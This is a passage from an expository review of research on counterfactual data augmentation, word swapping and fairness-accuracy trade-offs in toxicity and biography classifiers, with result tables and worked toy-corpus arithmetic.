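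Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on the augmented text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. They measured stereotyping by comparing how likely a model was to begin a sentence with phrases such as "El ingeniero bueno" and "La ingeniera buena". Augmentation reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average without making the models' grammar worse. This is good evidence that CDA can work outside English, but the study didn't test text classifiers, so it doesn't show how CDA affects their accuracy.

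### Generators that correct the errors

A neural network can learn to write the whole gender-swapped copy instead of looking up words one at a time. It needs examples to learn from, but people rarely write the same text twice with the genders reversed. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator* makes its examples from dictionary swaps. One language model removes words that look out of place, such as "Spinster" before "of Science", and a second fills the gaps. A classifier discards any copy that still seems to be about the original gender. The generator then learns to turn the originals into the corrected copies, with a penalty if the gender of its output doesn't change.

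The generator handles "herself" correctly even though the dictionary lacks the word. But it also makes changes that the swap doesn't require. It turned one woman's "Bachelor of Nursing" into a man's "Master of Nursing", and "I couldn't read an article" into "I didn't even read an article".

The generator's effect on fairness was mixed. On a deliberately skewed sample of the Bias in Bios biographies, the difference in true positive rates between women and men fell from 0.105 to 0.043 with the generator and to 0.045 with dictionary swaps. On Civil Comments, the difference was 0.039 with the generator and 0.021 with dictionary swaps. The evaluation covered fluency and bias but not the classifiers' accuracy.

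Tokpo and Calders did measure accuracy in their next study, *FairFlow* (2024), which also removed the need for a handmade dictionary. The user supplies one pair of words, such as "she" and "he". A classifier finds other words in Wikipedia that carry the same distinction, and a second network produces the counterpart of each. The program then corrects the swapped text and trains a generator much as before.

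They tested BERT on three tasks. The first was to tell biographies in mostly male occupations from those in mostly female ones, and the second was to detect toxic comments. They deliberately skewed the training data for these two tasks. For example, 77% of the toxic comments were about women. The third task, which had no such skew, was to predict from the facts of a human rights case which group of European countries the defendant state belonged to. All three test sets were balanced by gender and label. The gaps in the table are differences in true positive rate, in percentage points.

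| Training data | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap | Comments: accuracy | Comments: gap | Court cases: accuracy | Court cases: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original only | 91.2% | 13.3 | 88.5% | 12.0 | 97.6% | 0.0 |
| Dictionary swaps | 92.5% | 5.5 | 90.3% | 1.0 | 97.8% | 3.0 |
| Generator, handmade dictionary | 93.0% | 4.4 | 90.8% | 0.5 | 98.1% | 0.0 |
| Generator, automatic dictionary | 92.8% | 5.7 | 90.0% | 4.0 | 98.3% | 1.0 |

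Even crude dictionary swaps raised accuracy on the two skewed tasks, as expected when relying on gender no longer helps a classifier on the test data. With the same handmade dictionary, the corrected generator added at most 0.5 percentage points, or about 18 more correct classifications among the 4,000 test biographies and 5 more among the 1,000 test comments. The paper also reports F1 scores of around 50%, but ordinary F1 can't be that low for a classifier that is over 90% accurate on balanced data, so the accuracy figures are the ones to use.

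It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the correction step. In the 2023 study, a generator trained on uncorrected swaps changed the gender of only 66% of the biographies, compared with 99% for the full system. In the 2024 study, a similar generator trained on uncorrected swaps reached 98.7%.

Large language models can now do the rewriting without special training, though not always well. Tokpo and Calders asked two of them to swap the gender in a biography of a beauty queen who had won Miss Earth. Swapping words with a dictionary had changed her to a man but left the title as "Miss Earth". ChatGPT changed the title to "Mr. Earth", while a small Llama 3 model changed it to "Mister Hero".

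*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (February 2026) uses the same small Llama 3 model to rewrite swapped sentences with more context. It then drops the 30% of rewrites whose meaning seems most uncertain under the model being debiased, and trains that model on the rest before it is adapted to a particular task.

The results suggest that training on unnatural copies can make a language model worse at handling ordinary text. Before any debiasing, BERT chose a meaningful completion over a meaningless one 79.9% of the time. This fell to 68.4% after training on plain swaps and to 78.7% after training on the rewritten ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-2 were 77.5%, 69.6% and 75.3%. Both kinds of training made the models slightly less likely to choose stereotypes, and the rewritten text worked a little better.

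The study measured classifier accuracy after further training on film reviews and on two tasks about how pairs of sentences relate. BERT did better with the rewritten sentences than with plain swaps on one task, and about as well or slightly better on the other two. The difference in true positive rate on Bias in Bios was about the same with either method. These tests have limited bearing on CDA for classifiers because the swapped text was used in an earlier stage of training, not in the labelled data. The three accuracy tasks also have little to do with gender.

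### Keeping only plausible swaps

Fluent copies can still have the wrong label. A post that tells Mexicans to go back to their own countries is still hateful if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but not if "women" does. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, try to exclude swaps of the second kind by asking how natural each one is. For a post x and a swapped copy x′, they keep the copy only if

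P(x′) ≥ P(x)

where P is the probability that the language model GPT-2 gives to the whole text, found by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the words before it. The method makes deliberate use of GPT-2's own biases. A stereotype about Muslims and terrorism should become less probable if another group replaces Muslims, so the program rejects the swap.

They tried the method on about two million posts from Gab that mention one of 77 identity terms. In 2.9% of the posts, the original term was more probable than any other, so no swap was allowed. Three annotators, who were the researchers themselves, saw 500 of these posts with the term blanked out. They picked the right term from four options 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so the posts seem specific to one group. The method was less reliable at choosing between two possible swaps. Annotators agreed with its choice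 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used the copies for logit pairing with BERT instead of adding them to the training data. The table compares several ways of choosing the copies. The gap is how much the logit changes when the identity term is replaced in simple sentences such as "You are a kind ___", so it can't be compared with gaps measured in scores.

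| Method | Gab: F1 | Gab: gap | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.733 | 1.99 | 0.785 | 1.16 |
| Masking | 0.712 | 1.99 | 0.709 | 1.16 |
| Pairing, all swaps, harmless posts only | 0.700 | 1.98 | 0.776 | 0.98 |
| Pairing, swaps within a category such as race | 0.621 | 2.24 | 0.803 | 1.06 |
| Pairing, random words | 0.665 | 1.24 | 0.806 | 0.99 |
| Pairing, plausible swaps only | 0.733 | 0.87 | 0.820 | 0.53 |

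Keeping only plausible swaps more than halved the gap on both datasets. It was also the only form of pairing that didn't lower F1 on Gab, and it had the highest F1 on Stormfront. The researchers evidently didn't mask the test sentences, because masking those as well would have produced a gap of zero.

These results are good, but they don't show that the filter works by removing copies with the wrong label. Swaps within a category, such as one racial group for another, should seldom change the label, yet they gave the lowest F1 on Gab. On Stormfront, even random words raised F1 by two percentage points. The gap also fell on stereotypical sentences, from 2.22 to 0.75 for the Gab model, although the filter should exclude many such pairs. Garg and colleagues saw a similar spillover from harmless comments to toxic ones.

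The filter also made false positive rates more even across groups. On harmless sentences from the New York Times, the standard deviation of the rate across identity terms fell from 6.6 to 2.4 for the Gab model and from 11.5 to 2.0 for the Stormfront model. True positive rates remained about as uneven as before.

### Edits that change the label

"Counterfactually augmented data" can also mean something close to the opposite of CDA. In a method that Kaushik and colleagues introduced in 2020, people edit a text as little as possible to change its correct label, for example by replacing "brilliant" with "dull" to make a positive film review negative. This is meant to teach the classifier which words really determine the label.

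The two methods can push the weight of an identity term in opposite directions. Suppose editors take 100 sexist tweets containing "women" and write a harmless version of each by replacing "women" with "people". Every tweet with "women" is then sexist and every tweet with "people" is harmless, so the word alone predicts the label. CDA would instead add copies with "men" and keep the label "sexist", so neither word would predict the label better than the other.

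Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested whether training on label-changing edits causes false positives. They trained logistic regression and BERT to detect sexism and hate speech, using training data with and without texts that crowdworkers or experts had edited. They tested the classifiers on tweets that contain identity terms and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that includes many harmless uses of such terms. The table gives the results for BERT, with F1 averaged over the two classes.

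| Test | F1: original data | F1: with edits | False positives: original data | False positives: with edits | False negatives: original data | False negatives: with edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, tweets | 0.60 | 0.65 | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.67 | 0.88 | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, tweets | 0.57 | 0.65 | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 0.49 | 0.53 | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

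The edits raised F1 on every test, but they also raised the false positive rate on three of the four. For logistic regression, both measures rose on all four. A developer who looked only at F1 would miss a large increase in false positives on harmless text about women and minorities.

Part of the increase comes from BERT flagging more text of every kind. On the tweets about women, its average class accuracy rose from 60% to 65%, so it did learn something about sexism from the edits, and a higher threshold would probably remove some of the false alarms. On the sexism cases in HateCheck, average class accuracy stayed at about 55%, so BERT flagged more cases in both classes but got no better at telling them apart.

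The exception, BERT on the hate speech cases in HateCheck, improved on every measure. Sen and colleagues point out that 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, which may be why BERT learned to classify sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. When they trained versions of BERT on particular kinds of edit, the versions trained on edits to identity terms produced the most false positives on HateCheck, for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, mixing these edits with others, such as adding "not", reduced false positives without lowering F1.

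*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines label-changing edits with gender swaps. A language model breaks a text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. The program then compares which words several classifiers rely on. It rewrites statements containing words that most of the classifiers rely on, so that the label changes, and keeps statements containing words that only a few rely on. Those less widely used words are more likely to be misleading. The program also swaps gendered words, and a language model then turns the statements back into prose.

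Jin and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy rose from 91.5% to 95.4% on IMDB film reviews, and from 82.4% to 91.1% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, it rose from 52.3% to 87.2%. But these gains come from the whole procedure, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of swapping gender.

The evidence on fairness comes from a separate version of BERT that was trained further on the reviews and their rewritten copies, but not for classification. On two benchmarks, it preferred stereotypical sentences 51.4% and 52.0% of the time, compared with 58.6% and 59.7% for a version trained further on the original reviews alone. A score of 50% means no preference. Jin and colleagues didn't compare the classifiers' error rates on texts about women and men. CoBA can keep identity terms in place while it changes the label,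 which might avoid the false positives that Sen and colleagues found, but nobody has tested it on hate speech.

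## What a loss of accuracy means when the test data are biased

When a debiasing method lowers a classifier's accuracy, the classifier may have lost information that helps it judge texts correctly, in which case it will also do worse in practice. Or it may have stopped relying on a bias in the data. If the test set shares that bias, you can't tell from the drop in accuracy alone which of these happened.

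### Two rules for the toy corpus

On the toy corpus, the unedited classifier follows a simple rule, rule A, which labels every comment containing "gay" as toxic and all others as harmless. After masking, deletion or CDA, the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 follows rule B, which labels every comment as harmless.

The rules differ only on the 100 comments containing "gay". If a share p of these are toxic, A's accuracy minus B's is 10 × (2p − 1) percentage points, so A is more accurate whenever more than half of them are toxic.

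| Comments | "Gay" comments that are toxic | Other comments that are toxic | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy corpus | 60 of 100 | 140 of 900 | 82% | 80% |
| Fewer toxic "gay" comments | 10 of 100 | 140 of 900 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with overall toxicity still 20% | 10 of 100 | 190 of 900 | 72% | 80% |

A site could end up in the second or third row if the people who built the corpus had searched for abuse, as Waseem and Hovy did, and so collected too few harmless comments with "gay". Mistaken labels have a similar effect. Suppose the raters wrongly marked 50 harmless comments with "gay" as toxic. Then the true accuracy on the toy corpus itself is 85% for B and 77% for A, but the accuracy measured against the labels is 80% for B and 82% for A.

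If the labels are correct and the site resembles the corpus, B's lower accuracy is a real loss. B misses all 60 toxic comments with "gay", while A catches them but raises 40 false alarms. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. On the toy corpus, B is better only if a false alarm is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed toxic comment. If instead 10% of the comments with "gay" are toxic, A is better only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

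### Small groups and overall accuracy

Overall accuracy can also hide a serious loss, even when every label is correct. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 comments in a test set contain identity terms. If accuracy on those 200 comments falls by 10 percentage points, the classifier makes 20 more mistakes, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. At an overall accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.3 points, so a developer could easily dismiss the drop as noise.

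By the same arithmetic, an overall loss of 0.5 points could mean a loss of 25 points on the comments that mention a group. Benefits can also fail to show in the total, because 20 new mistakes elsewhere would offset 20 fewer false alarms on comments about gay people. This is part of the reason Garg and colleagues' AUC hardly changed.

Almost all biographies contain a pronoun, so accuracy on the whole test set is close to accuracy on the texts that scrubbing changes. The small losses in the biography experiments are therefore more reassuring than equally small losses on toxic comments.

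### When ignoring identity has to cost accuracy

The most accurate possible classifier works out the probability C that a text is toxic, given everything in it, and flags the text if C is at least 0.5. Its error rate is the average of min(C, 1 − C), known as the Bayes error. In the toy corpus, where the only clues are "gay" and "straight", this is

(100 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.10 + 800 × 0.1625) / 1,000 = 18%

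so no classifier limited to those clues can do better than 82%. Masking merges the two words and raises the Bayes error to 20%.

Hiding a word raises the Bayes error only if the word moves some texts across the 0.5 threshold. If 45% of the comments with "gay" were toxic, the best rule would flag nothing with or without the word, so hiding it wouldn't affect accuracy. The scores would still become less informative, and AUC would fall. In the biographies, "she" changes the odds of an occupation but rarely changes which one is most likely, which probably helps explain why scrubbing reduced accuracy so little.

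Fairness requirements can raise the lowest possible error further. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, show how to estimate this limit from the probabilities and group memberships alone, without the texts. The limit depends on the data, on the fairness measure and on how large a gap the developer will tolerate. For demographic parity between two groups, the most accurate classifier flags a text when

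C ≥ 1/2 + (2a − 1)λ / (2π_a)

where a is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and π_a is the group's share of the data. The number λ is zero when there is no fairness requirement and moves further from zero as the requirement gets stricter. The two groups therefore get different thresholds. A classifier that can't see the group can't do this, so removing identity words may cost more accuracy than necessary if the aim is to close a group gap. But separate thresholds violate counterfactual fairness, because swapping the identity term can change the decision.

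Demographic parity can lower the accuracy of even a perfect classifier, as with the comments about men and women in Chen and colleagues' work. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarises a proof by Zhao and Gordon that parity forces extra errors when the groups' true rates differ. In the toy corpus, a perfect moderator would flag 60 of the 100 "gay" comments and 10 of the 100 "straight" ones. A moderator who has to flag the same number from each set must make at least 50 mistakes, for example by letting 50 toxic comments through. Requiring equal error rates would not force a perfect moderator to make mistakes, because their error rate is already zero for both groups.

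For counterfactual fairness, the cost depends on how much the identity adds to what the rest of the text reveals. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove that the best fair classifier takes the scores that an unconstrained classifier would give a text and its counterfactual, and averages them, weighted by the groups' shares. They measure the loss in cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −log of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Compared with the unconstrained classifier, the average penalty rises by

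I(A; Y | U)

where A is the identity, Y is the label and U is the underlying content that doesn't depend on identity. The expression, called conditional mutual information, measures how much A reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows U. It is zero if the identity adds nothing.

For the 200 toy comments with "gay" or "straight", the best fair score is 0.35, the average of 0.60 and 0.10. Masking and CDA give the same score. It raises the average penalty from 0.72 to 0.93 bits. For an asymmetric pair such as "that's so gay" and "that's so straight", the penalty rises from zero to one bit if both phrases are equally common, the same as for a coin toss. The label in this pair depends entirely on the identity word, so the loss remains no matter how carefully people label the data.

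Zhou, Liu and their colleagues also show that training on originals and perfect counterfactual copies with the same labels leads to the same averaged scores. CDA can therefore reduce performance even if every copy is flawless. Their proof assumes that identity is independent of the rest of the content and that each text has exactly one counterfactual, and neither is exactly true of real comments. It also treats the labels as correct. If raters judge comments about gay people too harshly, part of the measured loss of performance occurs because the classifier no longer reproduces the raters' mistakes.

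### Changes between training and use

A classifier that ignores identity has an advantage if the link between identity and label changes after training. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

where X(z) is the text as it would have been if the attribute had the value z. They consider changes that alter only the incidental association between Z and the label. The causal relationships and the overall share of each label stay the same, as in the third row of the table of rules, where B stays at 80% and A falls to 72%.

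They prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant classifier that does best on the training data is also the best invariant classifier in the new setting. The conditions depend on whether the label affects the text, as a person's occupation affects their biography, or the text affects the label, as a comment affects a rater's judgment. The proof for the second case requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that nothing in the text both depends on the identity and affects the label. The comment "That's so gay" breaks this condition because the identity word is also what makes it insulting.

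But an invariant classifier isn't always the safest choice, because it discards everything that depends on Z, even evidence that would be useful in every setting. If the association is purely spurious, there is no such evidence. Veitch and colleagues show that in that case the invariant classifier has the best worst-case performance, provided that no value of Z determines the label by itself.

They tested the theory with BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. One task was to predict whether readers would find a review helpful, with the review's sentiment as the attribute to ignore. They chose the training data so that only 30% of positive reviews counted as helpful and 30% of negative ones as unhelpful, then varied this percentage in the test data. When it reached 80%, ordinary BERT did worse than chance. Versions trained with a penalty for differences between the scores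 of positive and negative reviews did somewhat worse than ordinary BERT on data like the training set, but better when the association between sentiment and helpfulness changed.

In a second experiment, the task was to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In the training data, sentences with words such as "not" were usually contradictions. The penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, and overall accuracy fell only slightly. Neither experiment involved identity terms or swapped copies, but both show that a small loss of accuracy on data like the training data can come with a large gain on other examples.

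Anthis and Veitch prove a stronger result for data with a selection bias. Suppose identity and label are associated only because both affected which texts entered the dataset, and each label has the same overall share in the biased data as in the unbiased population. Then the best counterfactually fair classifier on the biased data is the most accurate of all classifiers, fair or unfair, on the unbiased population. There is no such simple guarantee when the labels are wrong, because the classifier still learns from them.

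The source of the bias also affects which remedies work and which measurements to trust. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines experiments in which Wick and colleagues added bias to clean data. Reweighting corrected selection bias but not label bias. With label bias, the measured accuracy is wrong, but the texts are still representative, so the difference in flagging rates between groups is the same on biased and clean data. With selection bias, that difference can be misleading too.

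Some researchers go further and argue that the data should represent a fairer world than the real one. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, define an ideal world in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome. They show that fairness and accuracy no longer conflict when accuracy is measured in that world, which they approximate in simulations and with American mortgage data.

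Their argument makes sense for lending, where past discrimination may have shaped who repays a loan, but it is much weaker for moderation. If gay people receive more abuse, comments that mention them are toxic more often, and a moderator has to deal with the comments people actually post. Treating that difference as a bias in the data would make missed abuse look harmless.

### Swapping several words at once

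*Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) reports one of the largest accuracy losses from CDA. Earlier methods often swapped one word at a time, turning "She is going to church" into "He is going to church" or "She is going to temple". Lohia's method can also swap both words, producing "He is going to temple". The method covers age, disability, race, nationality, gender and religion.

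Lohia measured the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one swapped copy gets a different predicted label. Lohia then added the copies that flipped to the training data with the original label and retrained the classifier. The table gives the results for all attributes together.

| Dataset | Classifier | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Relative fall | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
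| Toxic comments | Logistic regression | 4.55% | 2.77% | 39% | 3.2% |
| Film reviews | Neural network | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% | 2.7% |
| Spam text messages | Naive Bayes | 0.8% | 0.4% | 50% | 2.3% |

Lohia describes this as giving up about 3% of accuracy for a typical fairness gain of 30% to 40%, but the two percentages aren't comparable because the fairness gain is relative to a flip rate that was already low. Among 10,000 toxic or harmless comments, about 180 fewer had a prediction that a swap could change, while about 300 more had a prediction that didn't match the test label. That looks like a bad trade unless many of the new mismatches correct biased labels.

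The spam results suggest that they aren't. Before retraining, a swap could change the prediction for only 0.8% of messages. If retraining had only stopped the classifier from relying on identity words, it couldn't have lowered accuracy by much more than that. Accuracy fell by 2.3%, so most of the loss must have another cause.

Bad counterfactual copies are a likely cause of lost accuracy. Lohia's lists replace "god" with "devil", "losers" with "winners" and "treatment" with "no-treatment". The method also replaces other words that drive a prediction with their opposites, so "He is a polite white man" can become "He is a rude white man", with the label unchanged. In a film review or a toxic comment, swaps like these can easily reverse the correct label.

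All three test sets came from the same collections as the training data, and Lohia reports only total accuracy after retraining, with no error rates for comments about particular groups. The toxic comments in the test set probably share any bias the classifier learned in training, so a drop in accuracy could mean that it lost useful information or that it lost some of that bias. The losses on reviews and spam are easier to interpret because there is less reason to expect those labels to be biased against a religion or nationality. These losses seem to come mostly from Lohia's procedure, so they shouldn't be treated as the normal effect of CDA on accuracy.

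### Trade-off curves for toxic comments

Most studies report a few points on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, draw whole curves with a single classifier. They train two sets of weights together, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for accuracy and fairness, and combine them as

θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

The user picks α after training, from 0 for the most accurate version of the model to 1 for the fairest. The fairness penalty is the difference between the two groups' average scores, so reducing it moves the model toward demographic parity.

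They applied this to toxic comments from Jigsaw, using BERT to represent each comment and a small network to classify it. For both gender and race, the error rate rose gradually as the gap between the groups narrowed, so a developer could reduce the gap modestly with a modest loss of accuracy.

The curves don't show how much of that loss is real. Some of it is unavoidable if comments about one group really are toxic more often. If raters' biases caused part of the difference between groups, part of the measured loss isn't real, but the test labels can't be used to check this because they come from the same raters. The curves also don't show how much deletion or CDA would reduce accuracy, because the method they measure doesn't change the text. On two census datasets, the same method was both more accurate and fairer than ordinary training, so a trade-off isn't inevitable.

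In *Fairly Accurate*, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) give exact figures for a similar trade-off on Davidson and colleagues' tweets. Their fairness target is equal accuracy on African American English and Standard American English. They kept BERT's representations fixed and trained only the final layer.

| Measure | Trained for overall accuracy | Trained for equal accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
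| Overall accuracy | 92.03% | 91.50% |
| Accuracy, Standard American English | 94.27% | 91.54% |
| Accuracy, African American English | 88.13% | 91.45% |
| False positive rate, Standard American English | 4.63% | 7.26% |
| False positive rate, African American English | 13.27% | 8.79% |

People had labelled 8,725 of the 9,027 tweets in African American English as hateful or offensive, so a rule that flagged every one of them would be about 97% accurate on those tweets. This makes it hard to judge from these labels whether closing a gap of six points justifies losing half a point of accuracy.

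The test set had roughly 1,800 tweets in African American English, only about 60 of them harmless. The published rates imply that BERT made about 60 fewer mistakes on these tweets. Of the mistakes it no longer made, only about three were false alarms, and nearly all the rest were tweets that BERT had previously passed and now flagged. Equal accuracy therefore led BERT to flag more of these tweets.

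That is an improvement only if the labels are right, and there is reason to doubt them. Kovatchev and colleagues cite a study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to call such tweets offensive after learning the author's likely dialect or race. Because accuracy on the test set measures how well BERT agrees with the original annotators, we can't use it to tell whether the change helped or harmed the people who wrote the tweets.

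### Test data with less bias

A better test would be to train a classifier on biased labels and score it on more reliable ones. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, did this with data on 856 school pupils. The training labels were people's predictions of how the pupils would do, and the researchers also had the actual outcomes. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored on people's predictions but more accurate when scored on the actual outcomes. The methods that had a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on people's predictions did worse on the actual outcomes.

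This is direct evidence that a biased test set can reverse the ranking of fairness methods. But the dataset is small and tabular, and none of the methods tested deleted or swapped words. Whether a pupil passed is also a more objective label than toxicity, which is always someone's judgement.

Researchers who work on text have mostly changed the mix of test examples instead, as in Park and colleagues' templates and FairFlow's balanced test sets. These tests can show that a classifier relied on a skew, but they can't measure how it would perform on a site where the groups receive different amounts of abuse, because balancing deliberately removes that difference.

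A developer can check this directly by labelling a fresh sample from the site. With 100 randomly chosen comments that contain "gay", the estimated share of toxic ones has a standard error of at most five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% from 10% and so to choose between rules A and B. The raters need enough context to recognise reclaimed words and friendly uses of dialect, or the new labels may repeat the old bias.
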